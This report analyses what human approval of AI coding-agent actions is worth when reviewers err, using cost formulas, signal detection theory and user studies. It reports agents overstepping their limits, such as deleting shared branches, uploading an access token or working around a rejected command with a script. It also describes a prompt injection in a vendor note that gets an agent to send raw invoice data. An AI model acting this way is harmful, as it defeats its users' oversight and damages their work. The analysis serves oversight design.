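# What human approval of AI agent actions is worth when reviewers make mistakes

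## What an approval step is meant to do

An AI agent is a program in which a language model runs commands, edits files, sends messages and calls other services for its user. Many agents stop before some of these actions and wait for a person to approve or reject them. This stop is called an approval step, and the person is the reviewer. In a coding agent, the reviewer is usually the developer who set the task. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found approval steps in 15 of the 21 production agent systems they examined as of April 2026.

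Agents sometimes propose actions that their users would not want, and some of those are hard to undo, so an approval step has a person review each action before it runs. But reviewing takes time on every request, including the many harmless ones, and the reviewer can still decide wrongly. Whether the step is worth having depends on how often the agent goes wrong, how much harm its mistakes do, and how good the reviewer is.

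### One request, from proposal to decision

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to fix a bug. The model changes some code and then proposes the command `npm test`, which runs the test script of a JavaScript project. The software around the model holds the command back and shows the developer an approval prompt, which Anthropic reproduces in its documentation. Because the software enforces this pause, instructions to the model can change what it proposes but not what Claude Code lets through.

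The developer sees a box headed "Bash command" (Bash is the command-line program that will run the command). The box contains a one-line description ("Run the test suite"), the command, and a question about whether to proceed, which the developer can answer in four ways.

- **Yes** runs this command once.
- **No** blocks it. If the developer types a reason, the model receives the reason and carries on with the task. A bare "No" in the main conversation ends the agent's turn.
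- **Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test \*** runs the command and saves a rule, in which the asterisk stands for any further text. From then on, matching commands run without a prompt in every session in the same code repository.
- **Yes, and switch to auto mode** runs the command and hands later decisions to an automated reviewer, a second model that judges actions in the developer's place. Not every prompt includes this option.

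The third answer, which other products call "always allow", is a much bigger decision than answering "Yes" to one command in one situation. By saving a rule, the developer approves every later command that fits the pattern, without seeing any of them. The rule matches the text of the command, but `npm test` runs whatever script the project's files assign to that name. The agent may be able to edit those files, in which case the same approved command could later do something different.

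Claude Code offers a lasting approval only when the prompt can display everything the approval would cover, and an approval for editing files lapses when the session ends. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, when a session enters auto mode, Claude Code also drops saved rules known to allow arbitrary code, including rules for package managers' "run" commands. Anthropic explains that many users set up these broad rules for convenience, and that leaving them active would hide the most dangerous commands from the automated reviewer. A human reviewer also doesn't see the commands that saved rules allow.

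### Which actions produce a request

No product requires approval for every action. An agent may read dozens of files before it changes one, and it would be useless if a person had to approve each read. Designers therefore have to decide which actions need approval, and their rules differ across three widely used products.

In Manual mode, whether Claude Code asks for approval depends on the type of action. It stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, but normally runs a built-in list of read-only commands, such as `ls` to list files and `grep` to search them, without a prompt. Manual mode used to be the usual starting point, but according to Anthropic's documentation, interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor start in auto mode from version 2.1.283 unless a setting changes this. Developers who want to see each request now have to opt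 in, though they can still write an "ask" rule that forces a prompt for a given command in any mode.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, determines whether to ask for approval mainly by where an action takes place. It runs inside a sandbox, where the operating system limits which files and network connections its commands can reach. Under the standard preset in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex can read and edit files and run commands inside the working directory without asking. It needs approval to edit files elsewhere or run a command that uses the network. It also needs approval for any connected-app call labeled "destructive", wherever the call originates. These requests go to the user by default, but the user can route them to an automated reviewer.

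In Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, sessions with the Copilot agent start with what Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* calls Manual permissions, unless the user or an organization has set another default. Under this setting, whether a terminal command needs approval depends largely on which command it is. Common read-only commands run without approval, while risky ones such as `rm` and `del`, which delete files, require it. The default answer to a request to run a terminal command is "Allow Once". The user can instead allow that exact command or a command prefix, either for the session or permanently.

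These choices determine which actions the reviewer judges. A developer in Manual mode sees many ordinary edits and an occasional dangerous command. A Codex user working on the same task sees fewer requests, all of them at the workspace boundary, and a larger share of those probably matter. But a harmful edit inside the Codex workspace never reaches the reviewer, so the value of the approval step can't include catching it.

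### The four outcomes

To count errors, we first need to define a harmful action, which here means one that a fully informed and careful user would have stopped. The definition depends on what the user would have wanted because the command alone often doesn't show whether an action is harmful. Anthropic's internal incident log includes three actions that would have been acceptable in other circumstances: one agent deleted remote branches (shared copies of code under development) after misreading an instruction, another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to change the structure of a live database.

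In another of Anthropic's examples, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent looked through the jobs on a shared cluster, picked the one with the closest name and tried to delete it. Deleting it would carry out the request if the job was the user's, but would be harmful if it belonged to a colleague. The definition also doesn't depend on how the agent came to propose the action. The reviewer's task is the same whether the agent exceeded its instructions, mistook a shared resource for a private one, or followed hostile text planted in a web page (an attack known as prompt injection).

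An action is either harmful or harmless, and the reviewer either approves or rejects it, so there are four possible outcomes. Each cell below shows the share of requests with that outcome and the resulting loss.

| | Reviewer approves | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful action** | False approval. Share: p(1 − h). Cost: L | Correct rejection. Share: ph. Avoids L |
| **Harmless action** | Correct approval. Share: (1 − p)(1 − f). No further cost | False rejection. Share: (1 − p)f. Cost: B |

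Every request in the table also costs c for the review itself, whatever the reviewer decides. The symbols have the following meanings. The dollar figures beside them are the costs in a running example, invented only to make the arithmetic concrete.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | Base rate | Share of actions reaching the reviewer that are harmful | 1% to begin with |
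| h | Catch rate | Share of harmful actions that the reviewer rejects | 100% if the reviewer never errs |
| f | False-rejection rate | Share of harmless actions that the reviewer rejects | 0% if the reviewer never errs |
| L | Loss | Cost of a harmful action that runs | $5,000 |
| B | Rejection cost | Cost of a harmless action wrongly rejected | $20 |
| c | Review cost | Cost of one review | $2 |

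A $5,000 loss might be several engineers spending a day or two restoring a database. The $20 covers the delay and the explaining when a reviewer blocks a harmless action, and the $2 is two minutes of a reviewer's time at $60 an hour. Losses vary greatly between actions, so L is best read as an average over the harmful actions of a given type.

The false-approval rate, 1 − h, is the share of harmful actions that the reviewer approves. The approval rate is the share of all requests that the reviewer approves, rightly or wrongly, which is the sum of the table's left-hand column. It is the easiest figure to collect and tends to be very high in practice, but it combines the best outcome in the table with the worst.

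### The rule for a reviewer who never errs

Start with a perfect reviewer, who rejects every harmful action and approves every harmless one. Without a review, the action runs, and the expected loss is the chance of harm times its cost, pL. With a review, nothing harmful runs and nothing harmless is held up, so the only cost is c. The review is worth the difference:

value of one review = pL − c

Consulting a perfect reviewer is worthwhile when the expected loss from an action, pL, exceeds the cost of the review, c, or equivalently when p exceeds c/L. In the running example, c/L is 2/5,000, or 0.04%, so review is worthwhile if more than one action in 2,500 is harmful. At a base rate of 1%, the expected loss is $50 per action, so a $2 review saves a net $48 on average.

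Of 10,000 requests at a base rate of 1%, 100 are harmful, and letting every request run loses $500,000. Reviewing all 10,000 costs $20,000 and prevents the whole loss, for a net saving of $480,000, or $48 a request. At a base rate of 0.01%, only one request is harmful. The same $20,000 of reviewing then prevents a loss of just $5,000, so the developer would do better to let every request run and accept that loss.

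The cutoff c/L is the simplest version of a review threshold, the estimated probability of harm above which an action goes to a reviewer. It falls as the potential loss L grows. If an action could do at most $50 of damage, a $2 review would be worthwhile only above a 4% chance of harm. If it could destroy $500,000 of work, the same review would be worthwhile above one chance in 250,000. This largely explains which actions the products allow without review. Listing files changes nothing, so it runs. In auto mode, Claude Code lets edits inside the project skip the automated reviewer because, Anthropic says, the developer can inspect them later through version control, which keeps earlier copies of each file. That keeps L small. Deleting files outside the project or sending data over the network can be impossible to reverse, so even a small p justifies a prompt.

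This report compares reviewing an action with letting it run. Products also allow a third option, a "deny" rule that forbids a type of action outright, but the example's figures understate what such a rule costs. At a base rate of 1%, they put the cost of refusing everything at about $20 a request, against an expected loss of $50 from running everything. That $20 is based on B, the cost of one mistaken refusal in a job that otherwise goes ahead. An agent that may never run a command it needs cannot finish the job, which costs much more than $20 a request.

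### What the rule takes for granted

The first assumption behind the formula pL − c is that **the reviewer is accurate**, which is why h, f and B do not appear in it. The rule treats each review as preventing the whole expected loss and counts no loss from blocking good work. But the prompt often omits the facts that make an action harmful. A developer who sees a command to delete a job by its number may not know whose job it is, and will have to find out or guess.

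The second assumption is that **the reviewer errs independently of the agent**. This matters a great deal when reviewers make mistakes, because the only harmful actions that reach an approval step are those the agent proposed, which are not a random sample of harmful actions. For example, an agent might mistake a shared database for a test copy because the two have similar names. The names may fool the developer too, and the agent's description of the command repeats the mistake. A reviewer who catches most harmful actions in general could still miss most of the ones the agent proposes.

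Last, the rule assumes that **the reviewer stays as accurate however many requests arrive**. The two-hundredth request of the day is assumed to cost the same $2 and get the same attention as the first, so the rule never gives a reason to hold back a request that clears the threshold. But at 0.04%, the developer in the running example has to read and approve 2,499 harmless requests for each harmful one, and still reject the harmful one every time.

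## How a reviewer's two kinds of error reduce the value of approval

A perfect reviewer prevents the whole expected loss, so one review is worth pL − c. Real reviewers approve some harmful actions and reject some harmless ones. A false approval does not prevent the loss L, and a false rejection adds a separate loss B that would not occur without the approval step.

### The value of one review

We value a fallible reviewer by comparing the expected loss from a request with and without review. If the action runs without review, the expected loss is pL. Review changes this to p(1 − h)L from false approvals plus (1 − p)fB from false rejections, plus c for the review itself.

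The value of the review, V, is the cost without it minus the cost with it:

V = pL − [p(1 − h)L + (1 − p)fB + c]

V = phL − (1 − p)fB − c

The first term is the loss the reviewer prevents, the second is the loss from wrongly blocked work, and the third is the reviewer's time. If h is 1 and f is 0, the formula reduces to pL − c. False approvals are not deducted separately because those actions would have run anyway, so reviewing them prevents no loss.

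### The base rate at which review breaks even

V rises with the base rate, since more harmful requests mean more chances to prevent a loss and fewer chances to block good work. Setting V to zero and collecting the terms in p gives

p(hL + fB) = c + fB

p* = (c + fB)/(hL + fB)

Review is worthwhile when p exceeds the break-even point p*. For a perfect reviewer, p* is c/L, the threshold from the previous section. A lower catch rate shrinks the denominator of p*, and a higher false-rejection rate mainly increases the numerator, so both raise p*.

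The same algebra is well established in medicine. Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, derive an identical threshold for deciding whether to test a patient. Disease corresponds to harm, and treating a healthy patient corresponds to rejecting a harmless action. They trace the value formula to Peirce's 1884 work on tornado forecasts and the testing threshold to Pauker and Kassirer (1980).

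Some recent models of human review omit the reviewer's errors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) places approval steps by comparing the expected harm of an unreviewed action with the cost of reviewing it, which in effect assumes that a reviewed action is safe. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) counts errors only in cases that a classifier decides alone.

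Ignoring the errors a reviewer misses can greatly understate the error rate at which checking becomes worthwhile. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an automated reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, checked financial statements under a prompt that set a full check at 27 minutes and an escaped error at 600 minutes. If a full check finds every error, checking everything saves time on average when the error rate is above 27/600, or 4.5%. The model mostly switched from checking nothing to checking everything near that rate. If a full check found only 60% of the errors, the break-even rate would be 7.5%.

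### Three reviewers compared

The table compares three reviewers in the running example, with a base rate of 1%, L = $5,000, B = $20 and c = $2. The 13.6% catch rate comes from a measurement explained in the section on measuring missed harmful actions.

| | Perfect reviewer | 60% reviewer | 13.6% reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate, h | 100% | 60% | 13.6% |
| False-rejection rate, f | 0% | 5% | 3% |
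| Loss prevented per request, phL | $50.00 | $30.00 | $6.80 |
| Cost of false rejections, (1 − p)fB | $0.00 | $0.99 | $0.59 |
| Review cost, c | $2.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| **Value of one review, V** | **$48.00** | **$27.01** | **$4.21** |
| Break-even base rate, p* | 0.04% | 0.10% | 0.38% |

Even the reviewer who catches 13.6% of harmful actions saves the developer money at this base rate, because a harmful action costs 2,500 times as much as a review. Over 10,000 requests, that reviewer stops about 14 of the 100 harmful actions and wrongly rejects 297 harmless ones. The net saving is about $42,000, but the harmful actions that get through still cost $432,000.

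The weak reviewer makes 13.6% of the perfect reviewer's catches but delivers only about 9% of the value, because each review costs $2 even when the reviewer notices nothing, and false rejections reduce the value a little more.

If the base rate drops to 0.1%, the ranking stays the same, but a perfect review is then worth $3.00, the 60% reviewer just breaks even, and the 13.6% reviewer loses $1.92 on every request. A developer who installs a safer agent could therefore turn a worthwhile approval step into a waste of money, even if the reviewer is as accurate as before.

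### Why overall accuracy is a poor guide

*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) uses a single figure, the share of decisions the reviewer gets right, in place of h and f. The paper studies when a classifier should refer a case to an expert. Its classifier predicts whether river water is warm enough to endanger salmon. In the main scenario, the penalty is 100 units for missing a dangerous day, three for a false alarm and one for a review. The method refers a case only if the review penalty plus the expected penalty from the expert's mistakes is less than the expected penalty from trusting the classifier.

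Their rule matches the formula for V if the reviewer is equally accurate on harmful and harmless actions, so that h is the accuracy and f is one minus the accuracy. But this reviewer catches only 13.6% of harmful actions, while correctly approving 97% of harmless ones. Because 99% of requests are harmless, about 96% of the reviewer's decisions are right. Using that accuracy in the rule would give a value of about $45 per review, more than ten times the real value of $4.21.

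A useful reviewer can also look harmful when judged by accuracy. Yu and colleagues prove that referring a set of cases to an expert raises overall accuracy only if the expert is more accurate than the classifier on those cases. In their test, the predicted break-even accuracy was 93.05%, and the measured value fell between 90% and 95%. Approving every request in the running example is 99% accurate, so both fallible reviewers would lower accuracy even though both save money. The 60% reviewer is right slightly less often than the 13.6% reviewer but is worth more than six times as much.

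### Which error matters more

Raising the catch rate by one percentage point adds pL/100 to the value of a review, and lowering the false-rejection rate by one point adds (1 − p)B/100. At a base rate of 1%, these gains are 50 cents and about 20 cents, so improving the catch rate by a point is worth about two and a half times as much. If L were $500,000, the gain from the catch rate would rise to $50, while the gain from the false-rejection rate would stay at about 20 cents. For actions that could destroy a production database, nearly all the value of review therefore comes from catching them.

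When harmful actions are rare enough, reducing false rejections is worth more than catching more harmful actions. A one-point improvement in either rate is worth the same at p = B/(L + B), which is 0.40% in the example. At 0.1%, raising the catch rate by one percentage point is worth 5 cents, while lowering the false rejection rate by one point is still worth about 20 cents.

At 0.01%, the 60% reviewer prevents 30 cents of expected loss per request and causes about $1 of wrongly blocked work. That approval step would lose money even if reviews took no time, because the reviewer blocks too much good work for each harmful action stopped.

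The rejection rates for good and bad actions often move together, since a reviewer who becomes more suspicious usually rejects more of both. Further measurement is needed to distinguish the reviewer's ability to tell good actions from bad ones (sensitivity) from their readiness to reject (criterion).

### When no base rate justifies review

If every request were harmful, a review would cost c and prevent an average loss of hL, where h is the share of harmful actions the reviewer catches and L is the loss from each one. When hL is no greater than c, reviewing is no better than letting the actions run, however common harmful requests are. With a $2 review, this happens when the loss is below about $15 for a reviewer who catches 13.6% of harmful actions, and below $2 for one who catches them all.

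Losses this small justify review only in the extreme case where every action an agent proposes is harmful, which is not normally true. If 1% of proposed actions are harmful, a perfect review is worth its cost once the loss exceeds $200. The 60% reviewer needs a loss of about $500, and the 13.6% reviewer about $1,900. An approval step with a weak reviewer may therefore be worthwhile for database changes but useless for ordinary file edits.

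Another alternative to review is to block a type of action without asking anyone. Böttcher and Felder also derive an upper threshold, above which a doctor should treat the patient without testing, and blocking is the equivalent for an agent. If we take the example's $20 rejection cost literally, blocking everything costs $19.80 per request at a 1% base rate. Including the harmful actions that get through, using the 60% reviewer costs $22.99 and using the 13.6% reviewer costs $45.79.

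The $20 figure understates the cost of a blanket ban, as the previous section explained. Even so, the 13.6% reviewer beats a ban only if blocking a harmless action costs more than about $46 on average. A ban could easily cost less than that if the agent has a safe substitute for the action.

A positive V is also weak evidence that a reviewer has any judgment. Suppose a coin toss decided each request, so that h and f were both 50%. At a 1% base rate, with each wrong rejection still costing $20, V would be $25 − $9.90 − $2 = $13.10. The coin would appear to be worth three times as much as the 13.6% reviewer, simply because it blocks half of all requests.

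To beat both running everything and blocking everything at some base rate, the reviewer needs

(h − f) × LB/(L + B) > c

In the example, the catch rate must exceed the false-rejection rate by just over 10 percentage points. The 13.6% reviewer exceeds this minimum gap by about half a point and is the best choice only for base rates between 0.38% and 0.40%. If h equals f, review is not worthwhile at any base rate. The minimum gap assumes that B is the same for one mistaken rejection and for a complete ban. If B is higher for a ban, a weaker reviewer can still be worth using.

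### What happens after a rejection

The formula counts the full loss L as avoided whenever a reviewer correctly rejects an action. This overstates the benefit if the agent then causes the same loss while trying to finish its task another way. For example, if a developer rejects a command that deletes a directory, the agent might write a script that deletes the same files. A developer who gives a reason for the rejection therefore needs to rule out the harmful result as well as the particular command.

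Let r be the share of correct rejections after which the same harm happens by another route. The loss prevented falls to ph(1 − r)L:

V = ph(1 − r)L − (1 − p)fB − c

If half of the rejections fail in this way, the 60% reviewer is worth $12.01 per request instead of $27.01, and the 13.6% reviewer is worth $0.81. The 13.6% reviewer becomes worthless once r reaches about 62%, and the 60% reviewer becomes worthless at about 90%.

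If the new route triggers another request, the reviewer must reject both attempts to prevent the harm. If the two decisions were independent, the 60% reviewer would reject both 36% of the time and the 13.6% reviewer less than 2% of the time. In practice, a reviewer who recognized the danger once will probably recognize it again, unless the second version looks very different.

These effects are hard to estimate from records of an agent working alone. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a framework for deciding whether an agent is reliable enough to deploy, explains that an evaluator can replay saved results under different review rules if review happens after the agent has finished. But if a person intervenes during the task, the intervention changes what the agent does next, so the evaluator has to run or simulate the task with the reviewer in place. Most approval steps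 are interventions of this kind.

The reviewer's correction may also be wrong. If it only fails to fix a real problem, the review time is wasted and the loss remains. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of checks on payments in the US food-assistance program, varied the chance that a reviewer corrects a real error flagged by AI. Raising that chance from 60% to 100% increased the number of jurisdictions reaching the study's target from 17 to 21 when staff reviewed only flagged cases. When staff also did ordinary reviews, the number rose from 24 to 27.

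A mistaken correction does more damage when the original action was harmless. Suppose 1% of false rejections lead the agent to do something that loses $5,000. The average cost of a false rejection then rises from $20 to $70, and the value of the 13.6% reviewer drops from $4.21 to $2.72 per request. At 5%, a false rejection costs $270 on average and this reviewer loses $3.22 per request. The 60% reviewer is still worth $14.64, because the losses prevented exceed the cost of these mistakes.

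The harm from a reviewer's mistakes also depends on how the agent responds to feedback. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) separates the harm from giving in to mistaken criticism from the harm from ignoring a valid correction. An agent that resists all feedback avoids the first but increases the second. A change to the agent is sure to help, whatever share of the reviewer's corrections are wrong, only if it reduces one harm without increasing the other.

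### A rule for the errors that remain after review

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) gives a rule that combines these failures into one number, the residual error rate r_H, which is the probability that a field contains an error after review. The rule applies to software that reads a field such as an invoice total, which a person may then check. The software is right with probability q, an error costs L, and a review costs c.

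Accepting the field without a check has an expected cost of (1 − q)L. Reviewing it costs c + r_H L. Review is therefore cheaper if and only if

q < 1 − r_H − c/L

If the right-hand side is zero or less, review is never worthwhile. With the running example's costs and no residual errors, a person should check any field that is less than 99.96% likely to be correct. If 1% of reviewed fields still contain an error, the cutoff falls to 98.96%. Above that cutoff, an unreviewed field is wrong less often than a reviewed one, or so slightly more often that the difference doesn't justify the reviewer's time.

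The residual error rate is easy to confuse with the false-approval rate. The 60% reviewer approves 40% of harmful actions, but at a base rate of 1%, only 0.4% of all requests are both harmful and approved. If the base rate falls to 0.2%, that share falls to 0.08%. Someone who kept using 0.4% would conclude that review does more harm than good, when it is worth about $3 per request.

Lonkar treats r_H as fixed, which suits a reviewer who introduces errors at a steady rate, perhaps by mistyping amounts that were already correct. For a reviewer who misses a steady share of existing errors, r_H has to be measured again whenever the base rate changes. The rule is theoretical, and Lonkar measured no reviewers. He notes that a practical version may need to allow for delays, differences in skill, and errors that the review itself introduces.

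### How much an assumed success rate can change

Chatrath and colleagues tested how much the case for deploying an agent depends on the reviewer. They had 16 AI systems use patient records to answer 750 clinical audit questions, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. Each system rated its confidence in each answer. Answers rated below a set threshold would go to a person, and the rest would stand without review.

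The researchers chose each threshold on half of the cases, aiming to meet a reliability target with as little review as possible. They then checked it on the other half. A policy qualified if the lower confidence bound on its reliability met the target. With 31 targets and 16 systems, there were 496 policies.

Nobody measured how often people would resolve the referred cases correctly. The researchers assumed 90% in the main analysis, then repeated the whole procedure with four other values, using the same answers from the systems.

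| Assumed reviewer success | Policies that qualified, of 496 | Average share of cases sent to review |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 318 | 76.3% |
| 85% | 472 | 65.1% |
| 90% | 469 | 53.0% |
| 95% | 467 | 44.6% |
| 100% | 463 | 38.9% |

The number of qualifying policies changes greatly as the reviewers' success rate rises from 80% to 85%. At 80%, 311 of the 496 policies sent every case to a person, leaving the agent no independent role. Above 85%, the number of qualifying policies hardly changes, but the amount of review keeps falling. Someone who assumed perfect reviewers would plan for about half as much review as someone who assumed an 80% success rate.

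The number of qualifying policies declines slightly after 85% because of the selection procedure. Assuming better reviewers makes the target easier to reach on the first half of the cases, so the procedure lets the agent decide more cases alone. Some of those looser policies then fail on the second half. At a reliability target of 76%, for example, GPT-5.6-Luna qualified with reviewer success set at 80%, failed at 85% and qualified again at 90%. Its share of reviewed cases was 56.0% at the 80% setting and 41.6% at both higher settings, but only at 90% was the assumed reviewer success high enough to meet the target with that share.

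Chatrath and colleagues also report the lowest reviewer success rate at which each chosen policy would still qualify. At the 76% target, it was 66.1% for GPT-5.5 and 89.0% for GPT-5.6-Luna. A hospital could therefore greatly overestimate its reviewers and the GPT-5.5 policy would still qualify. The GPT-5.6-Luna policy would stop qualifying if reviewers fell just over one point short of the assumed 90%, because the lower confidence bound on its reliability would drop below 76%, even though the estimate itself would still be about 79%.

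## Telling a reviewer's ability apart from readiness to reject

The catch rate alone can't show whether a reviewer has become better at spotting danger or is just rejecting more of everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, measures the two separately.

### From an impression to a decision

Suppose the reviewer rates how dangerous each proposed action looks on a single scale. A command that deletes a folder of temporary files might look slightly dangerous, and one that deletes a folder called `backups` very dangerous. Harmful actions look more dangerous than harmless ones on average, but some harmless commands look alarming and some harmful ones look routine. The reviewer picks a point on the scale, called the criterion, and rejects every action above it.

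A reviewer who lowers the criterion for rejecting actions catches more harmful ones but also blocks more harmless ones. As long as some harmful and harmless actions look alike to the reviewer, no criterion avoids both errors. To reduce both at once, the reviewer needs information or skill that makes harmful actions easier to tell apart from harmless ones.

The standard version of the theory assumes that the impressions in each group follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), with the same spread in both groups. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centers of the two curves in standard deviations. If d′ is 0, the reviewer can't tell harmful actions from harmless ones.

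We can work out d′ from the catch rate h and the false-rejection rate f. Put the center of the harmless curve at 0, the center of the harmful curve at d′ and the reviewer's cutoff at x. Let z(q) be the point on a standard bell curve that has a share q of the curve below it, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The reviewer rejects whatever lies above x, which gives z(f) = −x and z(h) = d′ − x. Subtracting one from the other removes x:

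d′ = z(h) − z(f)

The theory usually measures the criterion from the midpoint between the two centers, so k = x − d′/2, or

k = −½[z(h) + z(f)]

Most texts call this quantity c, but this report uses k because c already stands for the review cost. A positive k means the reviewer is reluctant to reject, and a negative k means the reviewer rejects readily. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) uses the same two formulas to study when language models choose to act.

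The reviewer from the previous section who rejects 60% of harmful actions and 5% of harmless ones has a d′ of 1.90 and a k of 0.70. The reviewer who rejects 13.6% of harmful actions and 3% of harmless ones has a d′ of 0.78 and a k of 1.49. The second reviewer is worse at recognizing harmful actions and much more reluctant to reject. The coin toss, which seemed to be worth three times as much as the second reviewer, has a d′ of exactly 0.

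### Where the criterion should be

The best criterion depends on how common harmful actions are and on what each error costs. Suppose an action gives an impression that is R times as common among harmful actions as among harmless ones. This number is called the likelihood ratio. Before looking, the odds that the action is harmful are p to 1 − p. After looking, they are pR to 1 − p. Rejecting is the better choice when the loss it would prevent, weighted by pR, exceeds the cost of a wrong rejection, weighted by 1 − p:

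pR × L > (1 − p) × B

R > ((1 − p)/p) × (B/L)

The right-hand side is the best likelihood-ratio cutoff. The review cost c does not appear because the reviewer has already spent the time before deciding. If the curves are normal with equal spread, the cutoff's position on the scale is its natural logarithm, divided by d′.

In the running example, B/(L + B) is 20/5,020, so under the rule the reviewer should reject any action that, after review, has more than a 0.40% chance of being harmful. At a base rate of 1%, the average request is above that threshold before anyone has looked at it, so the reviewer should reject unless the action looks reassuring. At a base rate of 0.1%, the reviewer should approve unless what they see is at least about four times as likely to come from a harmful action as from a harmless one.

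If half of correct rejections fail because the agent then causes the same harm by another route, the cutoff doubles.

### Earlier work on people and automation

Researchers applied this theory to people supervising machines long before AI agents existed. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, studied control rooms, flight decks and automated factories, where an alarm alerts an operator who then checks whether anything is wrong. They modeled the alarm and the operator as two imperfect detectors that receive partly overlapping information. Designers usually set the alarm's threshold to best balance detections against false alarms for the alarm alone. Sorkin and Woods showed that this threshold is not the best one for the alarm and operator together, because the alarm also affects the operator's workload and how the operator monitors.

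An agent product's rules for when to ask permission act as an alarm in this sense. Rules that look well tuned when tested alone may produce a mix of requests that reviewers handle badly.

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes using signal detection theory to study people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs.

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, used the theory to ask how much a person in the loop contributes to a decision. Let X be the person's decision and Y the machine's classification. Their measure of the person's responsibility is

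H(X | Y) / H(X)

H(X) is the entropy of the person's decision, or how uncertain it is, and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once we know what the machine recommended. The measure is 0 if the person always follows the machine and 1 if the person's decisions are unrelated to its recommendations.

Douer and Meyer calculated the responsibility of an ideally rational operator of a weapon system that classifies targets. Although the operator made the final decision on every engagement, the operator's responsibility fell below 20% when the machine's sensitivity was more than double the operator's, and was close to zero when it was more than triple. They concluded that requiring a human in the loop does not ensure that the human has much influence on the outcome.

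Real people don't always defer when they should. For *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), Douer and Meyer had 60 students in a laboratory judge whether factory items, shown as rectangles, were defective. Defective items tended to be longer, and a red or green light showed a classification system's verdict. The lengths overlapped more for some students than for others, which gave the first group a d′ of 1 and the second a d′ of 2.3. Every student worked with both a weak system (d′ = 1) and a strong one (d′ = 2.3).

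The measured responsibility was close to the model's prediction in most cases. The large exception was the weaker students with the strong system, who took 46% of the responsibility when 12% would have been best. Their combined d′ with the system was 2.0, so they would have done better to ignore the rectangle and follow the light. So a reviewer who overrules a more accurate automated check can make approval decisions worse.

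The responsibility measure doesn't show whether a reviewer's influence helps. If the agent has proposed every action that reaches the reviewer, its recommendation is always "run this", so knowing it doesn't help predict the reviewer's decision. The reviewer then has 100% responsibility, but so would someone who decided by tossing a coin. We need d′ to find out whether the reviewer helps.

### Four approval prompts compared

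Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured both kinds of error in people approving agent actions. They studied requests that look harmless on their own but complete something the user has forbidden. In their main example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine.

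The researchers gave 80 people one of four approval interfaces, with 20 people on each.

- **The conventional prompt** showed a short description of the action.
- **The action-grounded prompt** added the exact tool arguments, such as the file and the recipient.
- **The chronological log** also showed the user's original instructions and everything the agent had done so far, in time order.
- **The Cumulative Consent Ledger** showed the same facts as the log but connected the earlier steps to the pending action. In the invoice example, it stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It did not label this a violation, so the reviewer still had to compare the result with the instructions.

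Each person decided on 12 requests, six harmful and six harmless, for a total of 960 decisions. The tasks involved email and calendars, cloud documents or procurement. The approval rates and times in the table are the researchers' results, and d′ and k come from the formulas above.

| Interface | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Sensitivity, d′ | Criterion, k | Median decision time |
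|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.26 | 0.75 | 16.3 s |
| Action-grounded prompt | 43.3% | 90.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 | 23.4 s |
| Chronological log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 | 38.6 s |
| Consent Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.77 | 0.19 | 33.2 s |

The share of harmful requests that people approved fell by more than half from the first interface to the last. A d′ of 1.26 means that a reviewer shown one harmful and one harmless request would pick the harmful one about 81% of the time. With a d′ of 1.77, the reviewer would do so about 90% of the time. But k also fell, so the people who saw more evidence were also more ready to reject.

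If the people with the conventional prompt had kept their d′ of 1.26 but rejected 14.2% of harmless requests, as the Ledger group did, they would have caught 57% of harmful requests instead of 45%. The Ledger group caught 76%. So about 12 points of the 31-point improvement came from a greater readiness to reject requests and about 19 from a better ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. If we raise d′ first and then the false-rejection rate, the split is about 11 and 20.

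Some of the gain in overall accuracy, from 68.3% to 80.8%, has the same explanation. When half of all requests are harmful, a reviewer gets the most decisions right with a neutral criterion (k = 0). Reviewers with the conventional prompt approved too readily for this test. With the same d′ and a neutral criterion, they would have been right about 73.5% of the time.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a much clearer case of a criterion moving by itself, though its reviewers were five language models. Each model checked recommendations against a user's requirements, and the researchers varied how detailed the accompanying claims of verification were. The models caught between 99.3% and 100% of wrong recommendations throughout, but the share of correct recommendations that the most susceptible model rejected rose from 58% to 96% as the claims became more detailed. Two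 Claude Opus models barely changed. The evidence against each wrong recommendation was always visible, so the results are weak evidence about errors that a reviewer has to uncover.

The approval study has several weaknesses. Its participants were unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Half of the requests they saw were harmful, whereas developers see far fewer harmful requests and may become readier to approve as a result. The researchers also did not preregister their analysis (publish a plan for it in advance), and they describe the findings as exploratory.

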